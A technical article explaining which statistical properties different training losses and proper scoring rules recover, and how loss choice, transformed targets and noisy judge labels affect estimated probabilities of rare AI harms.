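# What a training loss can recover: elicitable properties, scoring rules and the probabilities of rare harms

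## Outcomes, reports and losses

Many AI systems output a number about a possible harm. A content filter scores a picture for violence, and a medical model gives a patient's risk of stroke. Anyone who acts on such a number needs to know what it estimates. It could be the probability that some harm happens, the average size of the harm, or a level that the harm rarely exceeds, and these can differ enormously for the same action. If the system learned from data, what its number estimates depends largely on its loss function, the rule that penalised its errors during training. Since 1950 statisticians have worked out which features of an uncertain quantity a given loss function can recover.

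Even for widely used systems, the meaning of the number can be unclear. OpenAI offers developers a moderation service that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harmful content. Its guide describes the score as the model's "confidence" that the input contains such content. *OpenAI Moderation*, a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, calls the same scores "calibrated", which would mean that about 35% of the inputs with a score of 0.35 belong in the category. Yet OpenAI warned in earlier documentation, quoted in a forum post titled *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". In another post, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer wonders what to do about an image that failed moderation for violence with a score of only 0.35. The flag may still be sensible if 0.35 is a probability, since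 missing a violent image could do more harm than reviewing a harmless one, but there is no reason to compare the score with 50% if it is only a position on some internal scale.

### Two actions with the same average cost

The *outcome*, written Y, is the uncertain quantity that a system predicts. Here it is usually the amount of harm an action causes, in any convenient unit. The *report* is the number the system outputs before anyone knows the outcome. A *property* (also called a *statistical functional*) is a feature of the outcome's probability distribution, such as its mean.

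Suppose a system must report on two actions. Action A causes 1 unit of harm with probability 0.1, and action B causes 1,000 units with probability 0.0001. Each action otherwise causes no harm.

| Property of the cost | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 99.99 |
| Probability of a cost of at least 100 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 99% quantile | 1 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall over the worst 1% | 1 | 10 |

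The means agree because 0.1 × 1 and 0.0001 × 1,000 both equal 0.1. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is over a thousand times larger for B. The 99% quantile is the lowest level that the cost stays at or below with at least 99% probability. It is 0 for B, which costs nothing 99.99% of the time, so B looks safer by this measure even though it can cost 1,000.

Expected shortfall, also called conditional value-at-risk in finance, is the average cost within a stated worst fraction of cases. In a million runs of action B, about 100 cost 1,000 each and the rest cost nothing. The worst 1% is 10,000 runs, which include all 100 of those that cost 1,000, so the average there is 100,000 / 10,000 = 10. In a million runs of action A, about 100,000 cost 1 each, so every run in the worst 1% costs 1 and the average there is also 1.

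Each row is a correct answer to some question about how risky the actions are. A system that reports the mean perfectly will output 0.1 for both actions. That is enough for someone who cares only about total costs over a very large number of actions, but it doesn't help someone who must avoid a cost of 1,000.

Real systems also receive an *input*, written x, such as the text of a message or a description of the proposed action. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries and data scientists, stress that the input almost never fully determines the outcome. Two messages with the same words can have different consequences. The input does determine a conditional distribution, the distribution of Y given x, and a predictor has to describe either that whole distribution or some property of it. Every row of the table has a conditional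 version.

### Losses and the reports that minimise them

A *loss* L(r, y) assigns a penalty to a report r once the outcome turns out to be y. Lower is better. Squared error, (r − y)², and absolute error, |r − y|, are the most familiar examples. The *expected loss* of a report is its average penalty over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For action A under squared error it is 0.1 × (r − 1)² + 0.9 × r². A few values show how much depends on the choice of loss:

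| Report for action A | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Squared error is lowest at 0.1, the mean, and the next section proves that the mean minimises squared error in general. Absolute error is lowest at 0, the median. This is true for both action A and action B, so a predictor that minimises absolute error will report 0 for both.

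Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the definitions that later work has adopted. A loss is *strictly consistent* for a property if its expected value is smallest only when the report equals that property. Writing t for the true value of the property, the requirement is

E[L(t, Y)] ≤ E[L(r, Y)] for every report r, with equality only when r = t,

and it must hold for every distribution under consideration. A property is *elicitable* if at least one strictly consistent loss exists for it. Means and quantiles are elicitable. Variance and expected shortfall are not, so no single loss on a single reported number will recover them.

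The phrase "under consideration" matters when costs can be extreme. If the probability of very large costs falls slowly enough as the costs grow, a distribution can have a finite mean but an infinite variance. The expected squared error is then infinite for every report, so it cannot distinguish a good report from a bad one. Gneiting shows that the mean is still elicitable for such distributions, using losses that grow more slowly than squared error for large outcomes.

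*Regret* is the expected loss of a report minus the expected loss of the best report. For action A under squared error, a report of 0 has a regret of 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, and a report of 0.5 has a regret of 0.16. The best report still has an expected loss of 0.09 because the outcome is random, and no predictor with the same information can reduce it.

### Reports that are probabilities

Often the outcome Y is an *indicator*, equal to 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. Let p be the event's true probability and q the reported one. A loss for reported probabilities is a *proper scoring rule* if its expected value is smallest at q = p, and *strictly proper* if it is smallest only there. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the two best-known strictly proper rules. The Brier score is squared error on the indicator, (q − y)².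 Log loss, which machine learning calls cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability reported for the actual outcome. Absolute error is not proper. The cost of action A is always 0 or 1, so it is already an indicator, and the table above shows that expected absolute error is smallest at a report of 0 even though the event has a probability of 10%.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the events given a probability of 10% happen. Formally, P(Y = 1 | q) = q. This is a weaker requirement than giving the right probability in each case. Suppose a system sees actions A and B equally often and always reports a probability of 0.05005 that the action will cause harm. If that matches the overall frequency of harm, the system is calibrated, even though its report is about half the true probability for A and about 500 times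 the true probability for B. Fissler and colleagues therefore distinguish *auto-calibration*, which this system has, from *conditional calibration*, which requires the report to equal the true value of the property given everything in the input. They compare such a system to an insurer that assigns every driver the same risk regardless of age, health or accident history.

### Training and its ideal limit

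Nobody can compute an expected loss without knowing the true distribution, so training uses an average over data instead. Given n past cases with inputs xᵢ and known outcomes yᵢ, the training procedure adjusts a model m, which turns inputs into reports, so as to make

(1/n) Σ L(m(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as it can. With more and more independent cases, this average approaches the model's expected loss over the whole population of cases. That expected loss is in turn an average over inputs of the expected loss given each input. So a model that finds the best report for every input separately also has the lowest loss overall. If the loss is strictly consistent for the mean, the best possible model reports the conditional mean for essentially every input. Waghmare and Ziegel give the matching result for scoring rules: a rule is strictly proper exactly when, for any joint distribution of inputs and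 outcomes, only the true conditional distributions minimise its expected value.

Real models fall short of this. Fissler and colleagues divide a model's expected loss into four parts: the inherent unpredictability of the outcome; *approximation error*, which arises when the procedure chooses from too narrow a range of models; *estimation error*, which arises because a finite sample differs from the population; and *optimisation error*, which arises when the procedure stops before it finds the best fit to the data. The ideal limit assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model and perfect optimisation, so only the unpredictability remains. Recent work still relies on such assumptions. For instance, *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) assumes that the class of available models contains the true conditional probabilities, then shows that log loss and the Brier score are both smallest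 at those probabilities.

The limit is a useful starting point, even though no system reaches it, because better training cannot fix a loss whose minimum is in the wrong place. A system that learns the cost of action A under absolute error moves towards a report of 0, and more data only makes it more certain to get there. If the loss is right for the property, more data or a better model could reduce the errors that remain.

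Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that, in practice, developers train models from restricted families that probably do not contain the true probabilities. They prove that a form of calibration still follows if no sufficiently smooth adjustment of the model's outputs would lower the loss by much. They think well-trained neural networks plausibly meet this condition, but it guarantees only calibration, and the constant report of 0.05005 is calibrated even though it gives every case the same probability. The choice between strictly proper rules also matters when a model is imperfect. All of them score the true probabilities best in expectation, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data.

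### Where the theory came from

The theory began with weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters at the US Weather Bureau no reason for "hedging", or stating something other than what they believed. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who gave rain a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. (Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so these figures are twice what the formula above gives.) A longer series of 85 forecasts was poorly calibrated. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time. In 1956 McCarthy gave the first clear statement of what makes a scoring rule proper, and in 1971 Savage identified the losses that recover a mean. Osband extended the question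 to properties in general in unpublished work in 1985, the same year that Osband and Reichelstein published *Information-eliciting compensation schemes* in an economics journal. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the word "elicitable" in 2008. Gneiting brought this work together in a 2011 article in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, and *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) still takes its definitions from that article.

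In the article, Gneiting also objected that forecasters are often asked for a "best prediction" without being told which property to predict, and are then judged by whatever loss is customary. To illustrate the problem, Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset. One forecaster, the statistician, knew the process that generated the values and always reported the true conditional mean. The optimist reported 5 every day and the pessimist 0.05. Under squared error, the statistician had the lowest average loss, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error, the pessimist did slightly better than the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97. Under relative error, which divides the size of the mistake by the forecast, the optimist had the lowest loss.

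The statistician's forecasts were sound. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and in this simulation the median was less than half the mean. Absolute percentage error, which divides the absolute error by the outcome, was even worse, because a forecaster could score best by reporting a number barely above zero every day. In three business surveys from 1995 to 2007, between 44% and 52% of respondents used this measure.

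Gneiting proposes two remedies. Whoever requests a forecast can disclose the loss in advance, so that the forecaster can work out the best report for it, or can name an elicitable property and score the forecasts with a loss consistent for it. The US Census Bureau's plans fit neither remedy. The Bureau intended to check its population estimates against the 2010 census with five measures of accuracy, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Different properties minimise those two measures, so no estimation method could have minimised both.

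## Why squared error recovers the conditional mean

Write μ for the mean, E[Y]. The error of any report r splits into two parts, r − Y = (r − μ) + (μ − Y), and squaring both sides gives

(r − Y)² = (r − μ)² + 2(r − μ)(μ − Y) + (μ − Y)².

Now average over the possible outcomes. The first term on the right does not involve Y, so it stays as it is. In the middle term, 2(r − μ) is a constant and μ − Y averages to zero, because μ is the mean of Y. The last term averages to the variance. So

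E[(r − Y)²] = (r − μ)² + Var(Y).

The report does not affect the variance, so the best report is r = μ, and the regret of any other report is its squared distance from the mean. For action A, a report of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.4² + 0.09 = 0.25, as in the earlier table. The argument requires finite variance.

The same steps work when every expectation is conditional on an input x:

E[(r − Y)² | x] = (r − E[Y | x])² + Var(Y | x).

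Averaging the loss of a model m over inputs, with X for an input drawn at random, gives

E[(m(X) − Y)²] = E[(m(X) − E[Y | X])²] + E[Var(Y | X)].

Only the first term on the right depends on the model, and it is zero exactly when the model's output equals the conditional mean for essentially every input.

The best report depends only on the mean of the distribution. The expected squared error is (r − 0.1)² + 0.09 for action A and (r − 0.1)² + 99.99 for action B. Both are smallest at r = 0.1, although only B can cause a catastrophe. More data or a larger model will only bring a system's reports on the two actions closer together.

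### What the mean reveals about large costs

A report of 0.1 does put a limit on how likely a catastrophe can be. If harm is never negative, Markov's inequality holds for any positive level t:

P(Y ≥ t) ≤ E[Y] / t.

Costs of at least t contribute at least t × P(Y ≥ t) to the mean, and the remaining costs cannot lower it, so P(Y ≥ t) is at most E[Y]/t. For a mean of 0.1 and t = 100, this bound is 0.001, while the true probability is 0.0001 for B and 0 for A. At t = 1,000 the bound is 0.0001, which is exactly the probability that B costs 1,000. The mean alone cannot give a tighter bound, because for any t above the mean, an action that costs t with probability E[Y]/t and otherwise nothing meets the bound exactly.

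A strict enough limit on the mean therefore guarantees that catastrophes are rare, but it can also rule out actions that carry no risk of catastrophe. To guarantee that a harm of 1,000 or more has a probability of at most one in a million, the mean must be at most 0.001. That limit would rule out action A, whose harm never exceeds 1. The guarantee fails if Y counts benefits as negative harm, because an action that is equally likely to cause a harm of 1,000 or a benefit of 1,000 has a mean of 0.

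### Recovering the variance

Even an ideal model has a training loss of E[Var(Y | X)], the variance averaged over inputs, as the formula above shows. If a system sees actions A and B equally often, this loss is (0.09 + 99.99) / 2 = 50.04. A developer who knew that the model was ideal could infer from this figure that costs vary widely for at least one action, but not that the action is B, because two actions that each had a variance of 50.04 would give the same loss. With a real model, the developer also can't tell how much of the loss comes from the model's mistakes.

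A second output can recover the variance for each input. If squared error trains it to predict Y², its ideal value is E[Y² | x], and

Var(Y | x) = E[Y² | x] − (E[Y | x])².

The second output would be 0.1 for A and 100 for B. Subtracting 0.1² = 0.01 gives the right variances, 0.09 and 99.99. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, use this example to introduce *elicitation complexity*, the smallest number of outputs needed to compute a property. They prove that the variance needs two outputs, under a condition that rules out tricks such as encoding a whole distribution in the digits of one number.

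*Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) points out that a single output is enough to estimate the variance if the loss can use two independent outcomes for the same input. Half the squared difference between the outcomes, (Y₁ − Y₂)²/2, has the variance as its mean, so squared error can train the output to predict the variance. But this requires observing the same action twice in equivalent circumstances, which is seldom possible with serious harms.

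The second output also gives another bound on the probability of large costs. Applying Markov's inequality to Y² gives P(Y ≥ t) ≤ E[Y²]/t². At t = 100 this bound is 0.00001 for A, a hundred times tighter than the bound from the mean, and 0.01 for B, ten times looser.

### Other losses that recover the mean

Squared error belongs to a family called *Bregman losses*. Each comes from a convex function φ, one whose graph never bends downwards:

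L(r, y) = φ(y) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(y − r).

Geometrically, the loss is the height of the graph of φ above its tangent line at r, measured at y. If φ(y) = y², the loss is (r − y)². If φ(y) = −log y, which requires positive outcomes, the loss is y/r − log(y/r) − 1, which economists use to assess forecasts of volatility.

The report and the outcome interact only in the term φ′(r)y, which is linear in y. After averaging, this term becomes φ′(r)μ, so the mean is again the only feature of the distribution that can affect the best report. Navas (2026), in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*, gives the general version of the squared-error formula:

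E[L(r, Y)] = E[L(μ, Y)] + L(r, μ).

The first term on the right measures how spread out the outcomes are and does not depend on r. The second is the loss from reporting r when the outcome is μ. If φ is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, the second term is zero only at r = μ. Replacing squared error with another such loss therefore leaves the ideal report at 0.1 for both A and B, provided φ is defined at zero. Banerjee, Guo and Wang prove the corresponding result for conditional means in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*.

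Savage proved the converse in 1971, showing that under mild conditions only Bregman losses are consistent for the mean. Gneiting's statement of the theorem requires the loss to be non-negative, zero when the report equals the outcome, and continuous in the report. Its derivative with respect to the report must also exist and be continuous wherever the report and outcome differ. Such a loss is consistent for the mean, across all distributions confined to a bounded part of the permitted range, if and only if it has the Bregman form. When φ is strictly convex, the loss is strictly consistent for all distributions where E[Y] and E[φ(Y)] are finite.

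The main step of the proof needs only two possible outcomes. Let Y be a with probability p and b otherwise, and let r be the mean. If r is the best report, the expected loss must be flat there, so

p L′(r, a) + (1 − p) L′(r, b) = 0,

where L′ is the derivative with respect to the report. Since r is the mean, it is also true that p(r − a) + (1 − p)(r − b) = 0. Together these give

L′(r, a) / (r − a) = L′(r, b) / (r − b).

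This must hold for any a and b on either side of r, so the ratio can depend only on r. If we call it h(r), then L′(r, y) = h(r)(r − y), and integrating gives a Bregman loss whose φ has h as its second derivative.

A loss can recover the mean without penalising overestimates and underestimates equally. All Bregman losses recover it, but only squared error is symmetric. In *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, Patton (2019) studies a family of Bregman losses with φ(y) = 2e^(ay)/a², which approaches squared error as a approaches 0. At a = −1, reporting 0 when the outcome is 1 gives a loss of 0.74, while reporting 1 when the outcome is 0 gives a loss of 0.53. The mean still minimises the expected loss, so a developer can penalise underestimates of harm more heavily without biasing an ideal model.

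Weighting squared error is riskier. If the weight w(y) depends on the outcome, Gneiting shows that the best report becomes E[w(Y)Y]/E[w(Y)]. Counting every harmful case ten times would move the best report from 0.1 to 0.53 for A and to about 1 for B. Dividing squared error by r² to measure relative error makes the best report E[Y²]/E[Y], which is 1 for A and 1,000 for B. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) proves more generally that weights which depend on the predictions can favour a biased predictor over the true conditional mean. Positive weights that depend only on the input don't change the best report in the ideal limit, because they multiply the loss of every possible report for that input by the same number.

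### Reports from a fixed menu

A report can often take only certain values, such as the whole numbers on a severity scale, and the mean μ may not be one of them. The best permitted report is the one with the smallest L(r, μ). Under squared error this is the value nearest the mean, but under other Bregman losses it may be a different value.

Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, work this out for a yes/no outcome when the only permitted reports are 0 and 1. Under Patton's family of losses, the best report is 1 if the event's probability exceeds

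1/(1 − e^(−a)) − 1/a.

This cutoff is 0.5 under squared error, 0.81 for a = 5 and 0.19 for a = −5. At a = −20 the cutoff is 0.05, so the best report for action A would be 1, whereas under squared error it would be 0. If the system is free to report 0.1, that is the best report under all these losses.

Language models that grade text face a similar restriction, since they normally answer with one value on the scale. In *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) give the example of a product review to which a model assigns probability 0.3 of one star, 0.3 of three stars and 0.4 of five. The most likely rating is five, but the mean is 3.2. Choosing the most likely answer maximises the chance of an exact match, but can be a poor choice under squared error. Lukasik and colleagues instead drew 16 answers from the model and averaged them, giving more likely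 answers more weight. They tested this on rating the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Compared with picking the most likely token at each step, it reduced the root mean squared error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model, but only from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest.

Averaging relies on the model's probabilities being about right. *TRACT* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, warns that averaging can still leave large errors after fine-tuning with cross-entropy. One remedy is to apply squared error to the average during fine-tuning. For an action like B, the choice between the average and the most likely answer would matter a lot. A perfect grader's most likely answer would be "no harm", as would nearly all of any 16 samples, but the average over its full distribution would be 0.1.

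### Models too simple for the true mean

The choice of Bregman loss also matters when no setting of a model's parameters gives the true conditional mean for every input. Patton illustrates this with an outcome Y = X² + noise and a model that can only draw a straight line. If X has a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, each loss leads to a different best line, even with unlimited data:

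| Input x | True mean, x² | Best line for a = −0.5 | Best line for squared error | Best line for a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −0.25 | −2 | −7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.75 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.75 | 6 | 9 |

The slope of the expected loss for a given input is φ″(r)(r − μ), where μ is now the mean for that input. A model that reports μ for every input makes all these slopes zero, whatever φ″ is. A straight line has to accept larger errors on some inputs to reduce errors on others, and φ″ determines how much weight each error gets. For squared error, φ″ is constant. For Patton's losses it is 2e^(ar), so a positive a gives more weight to inputs with high reports, and the line for a = 0.25 fits well at x = 3 and badly at x = −1. If the reports are predicted harms, such a loss would favour accuracy on the actions that look most harmful.

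A developer could test for this problem by training with several losses and comparing the results, but a model can pass this test and still be wrong for individual inputs. Mühlemann and Ziegel (2025) prove in *T-calibration in semi-parametric models* that if one parameter setting is best under every consistent loss, and the model can shift all its reports by a small constant, then the model is calibrated at that setting. However, a model restricted to one constant report, such as the earlier 0.05005, would pass the test.

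The ranking of forecasters with different information can also depend on the loss, even if each reports the exact mean given what they know. In another of Patton's examples, one forecaster observes a mild influence that raises or lowers the outcome by 1 with equal probability. The other observes a crisis that happens 5% of the time and lowers the outcome by 5. The forecaster who observes the crisis does better under losses with a negative a, which give more weight to low reports, while the other does better under losses with larger values of a. Patton also found reversals in real forecasts of US inflation. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve's staff did better than a survey of professional forecasters, which did better than a survey of consumers, but the order changed under losses that penalised overestimates or underestimates more heavily.

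Patton therefore thinks it is generally not enough to name the property and score it with any consistent loss, which is one of Gneiting's two remedies. Forecasters should know the exact loss in advance so that they can fit an imperfect model to it. Even then, training on that loss is not always best. When data are limited, a different loss may introduce bias but give more stable estimates, and the gain in stability can outweigh the bias.

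## Probabilities as means: how the choice of target decides what is learned

Squared error can teach a system how likely a harm is if the system learns to predict whether any harm happens. The reports are then 0.1 for A and 0.0001 for B, which are the correct probabilities. When the system learns to predict the amount of harm instead, the same loss leads to reports of 0.1 for both, so it cannot teach the system how likely a harm is.

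This works because the probability of an event is the mean of its indicator. If I is the indicator of an event with probability p, then

E[I] = 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

The variance of I is p(1 − p), so the earlier formula for expected squared error becomes

E[(q − I)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

This is the expected Brier score of a report q. It is smallest only at q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The variance is never more than 0.25, so infinite variance cannot arise, however extreme the costs. Gneiting notes that other proper scoring rules for yes/no events are Bregman losses for the same reason. Log loss, for example, comes from φ(q) = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q).

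The event can be anything that someone can check afterwards. If it is "the cost is at least 100", the ideal reports are 0 for A and 0.0001 for B. A system can also predict the mean cost and the probability that any harm happens. Dividing the mean cost by that probability gives the average cost when harm happens, which is 1 for A and 1,000 for B.

### A probability for every level of harm

A single threshold gives little information about how bad the harm could be, because an action that might cause 100 units of harm and one that might cause a million can have the same probability of causing at least 100. More thresholds can distinguish them. For each threshold t, the exceedance probability P(Y ≥ t) is the mean of an indicator that equals 1 when Y ≥ t and 0 otherwise, so a system can have one output per threshold and train each with squared error, which is the Brier score for a binary outcome.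 Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that sums of proper scoring rules are also proper, so training can minimise the total of the Brier scores.

For A, the exceedance probability is 0.1 at every positive level up to 1 and 0 above that. For B, it is 0.0001 up to 1,000 and 0 above that. These probabilities determine the whole distribution, and therefore every property in the first table. The mean is the area under the exceedance curve, which is 0.1 × 1 for A and 0.0001 × 1,000 for B. The 99% quantile is the lowest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most 1%, so it can be read from the same curve without training a separate output with a quantile loss.

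A real system can only have a limited number of outputs. With levels of 1, 100 and 10,000, the ideal reports for B are 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0. They show that the worst cost is at least 100 and less than 10,000, but not that it is 1,000. Imperfect outputs can also contradict each other, such as by giving a cost of at least 1,000 a higher probability than a cost of at least 100. The system can prevent this by predicting the probability of reaching each level given that the cost has reached the one below, and multiplying these probabilities together.

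The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976, covers every level by integrating the Brier score over all of them. If F̂(t) is the reported probability that the outcome is at most t, then

CRPS(F̂, y) = ∫ (F̂(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt,

where 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if the outcome is at most t and 0 otherwise. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, it is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean and is the most popular score for numerical quantities in meteorology. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial portfolios, shows that the CRPS is also twice the average of a loss made for quantiles, taken over all quantile levels.

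The CRPS recovers a distribution only if the model can report one. If the model outputs a single number r, and r is treated as certain, then F̂ jumps from 0 to 1 at r and the CRPS reduces to absolute error. The best report is then 0 for both A and B.

Even when the report is a full distribution, the penalty for ignoring a rare catastrophe can be small. A report that harm is impossible has a regret of 0.1² × 1 = 0.01 for A, but only 0.0001² × 1,000 = 0.00001 for B. A developer can correct for this with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which multiplies the Brier score at each level by a chosen weight. The weights depend only on the level, not on the outcome, so the true probability is still the best report at each level. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) notes that this score is strictly proper whenever all the weights are positive. A weight of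 1,000 on every level above 1 would raise the regret for B to about 0.01.

The scale for measuring harm has a similar effect. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) compares two forecasts before and after cubing the quantity they predict. The CRPS switches from favouring one forecast to favouring the other at an outcome of 11.5 before cubing and about 11.9, in the original units, after cubing, so the change of scale reverses the ranking for outcomes in between. The logarithmic score ranks the forecasts the same way on both scales. As with the choice between proper scoring rules, the scale matters only when forecasts are imperfect.

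### Logarithms and other transformed targets

An indicator is one way of transforming an outcome before training on it. If the target is g(Y), the report that minimizes expected squared error is E[g(Y)]. Unless g is a straight line, this usually differs from g(E[Y]), so a developer who reverses the transformation afterwards will usually not get the mean of Y.

Training a system on the logarithms of probabilities, which is appealing when they range over many orders of magnitude, can make its reports too low. Suppose a system learns from another model's estimates of a probability, and for the same input the estimates are 0.01 half the time and 0.000001 the other half. Squared error on the estimates themselves trains the system to report their average, about 0.005. Their base-10 logarithms are −2 and −6, which average to −4, so squared error on the logarithms trains it to report 0.0001, fifty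 times lower. The higher report is correct if the estimates are noisy but right on average, or if each estimate is exact for a different kind of case and the system can't tell the two kinds apart.

Real estimates can differ by even more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The probability was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original question and 0.0015 for one rewording. If people used the two wordings equally often, the overall probability would be about 0.00075, but averaging the logarithms and converting back would give less than 10⁻⁷.

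Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, needed a loss that takes ratios seriously, because they were scoring estimates of probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They chose the Itakura–Saito loss, which is the earlier Bregman loss with φ(y) = −log y, applied to probabilities. They also gave results for squared error on logarithms, but pointed out that it is not a proper scoring rule. The difference is clear when the targets are 0.01 and 0.000001:

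| Average loss | Report of 0.005 | Report of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.000025 | 0.000049 |
| Itakura–Saito | 3.9 | 49 |
| Squared error on base-10 logarithms | 6.9 | 4.0 |

A system can still output a logarithm if the loss converts it back before comparing it with the outcome. Gneiting attributes to Osband the general result that if a loss is consistent for a property, applying the inverse of g to the report gives a loss that is consistent for g of that property. For example, the expected value of (eʳ − y)² is smallest when r is the logarithm of the mean of y, whereas the expected value of (r − log y)² is smallest when r is the mean of log y.

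Logarithms of costs can be even more misleading. A developer might train on the logarithm to stop a few huge costs from dominating the data, using log(1 + Y) because costs can be zero. With squared error as the loss, the ideal report after reversing the transformation is 0.072 for A and 0.0007 for B, so B would look about a hundred times safer even though the mean costs are equal. If the loss were still squared error but the target were Y², as in the earlier calculation of the variance, B would look a thousand times worse than A.

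### Graded ratings

Many datasets grade harm on a scale. Angell and colleagues scored answers with a *judge*, a model that labels the outputs of other models. Their judge came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and gives each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Squared error on such ratings recovers the mean rating, which is easy to mistake for a probability because it lies between 0 and 1. A mean of 0.3 could describe an action that always causes mild harm, rated 0.3, or an action with a 30% chance of severe harm, rated 1, and no harm otherwise.

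When the levels are evenly spaced, the mean rating is the spacing multiplied by the sum of the exceedance probabilities. For a StrongREJECT rating R,

E[R] = 0.25 × [P(R ≥ 0.25) + P(R ≥ 0.5) + P(R ≥ 0.75) + P(R = 1)].

A system that predicts the mean learns only this total. If it instead predicted each of the four probabilities separately, it could distinguish frequent mild harm from occasional severe harm.

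The mean also depends on numbers that someone has assigned to the levels. If severe harm counted as 10 instead of 1, the order of the levels would stay the same, but the 30% chance of severe harm would have a mean rating of 3 while the certain mild harm stayed at 0.3. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, therefore does not allow evaluators to code ordered levels as numbers and average them. Srivastava suggests estimating the probability of reaching a given level k, as a product of three factors:

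P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × P(level ≥ k, given the harm and the failure).

The first two factors are separate because a safeguard may stop a failure before it hurts anyone. A judge that sees only a model's answer can label failures, but it can't see what happens next. Even human labels may measure something other than harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5 by how willing the model was to comply, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. Malicious code could therefore count as harmful even if it wouldn't run. A system trained on these labels would estimate the probability of compliance.

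Turning a graded scale into an indicator also requires a cut-off, and each cut-off defines a different event with its own probability. Angell and colleagues counted a StrongREJECT score of 0.75 or more as harmful. For sycophancy and hallucination, they required scores of at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) measured how often AI assistants showed that they understood a safety problem. The rate was 62.7% with a cut-off of 3 on the judge's harm scale and 56.9% with a cut-off of 4. The study used 3, partly because human annotators put the rate at 66.2%.

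### When the labels are sometimes wrong

Suppose training uses a label Z that does not always match the true indicator I. Squared error recovers the mean of whatever target it gets, so the ideal report is the probability that Z = 1. Let s be the judge's *sensitivity*, the probability that it flags a harmful case, and let f be its *false-positive rate*, the probability that it flags a harmless one. Harmful cases contribute sp to the probability of a flag and harmless cases contribute f(1 − p), so

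P(Z = 1) = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

If the true probability of harm is one in a million, and the judge catches every harmful case but also flags 1% of harmless ones, the ideal report is 0.01000099, about ten thousand times the true probability. For an action that can never cause harm, the ideal report is 0.01, which is almost the same. Log loss leads to the same reports, and more data with the same kind of labels will not change them.

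If f and s are known, rearranging the formula gives the true probability from the label probability z:

p = (z − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges, with f and s estimated from human-labelled cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that s must exceed f, meaning that the judge does better than random guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when s is only slightly above f, because the denominator is then small.

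A developer can also build the correction into training by replacing each label Z with (Z − f)/(s − f). The mean of this target is p, so minimizing expected squared error recovers the true probability. In the example, the target would be 1 for flagged cases and about −0.0101 for all others.

For rare harms, the correction requires an extremely accurate value of f. Differentiating it shows that a small error δ in f shifts the estimate by about −δ(1 − p)/(s − f), while the same error in s shifts it by only −δp/(s − f). In the one-in-a-million example, where f is really 1% and s is 100%, different assumptions give these results:

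| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed sensitivity | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 80% | 0.00000125 |
| 0.99% | 100% | 0.0001 |
| 1.01% | 100% | −0.0001 |

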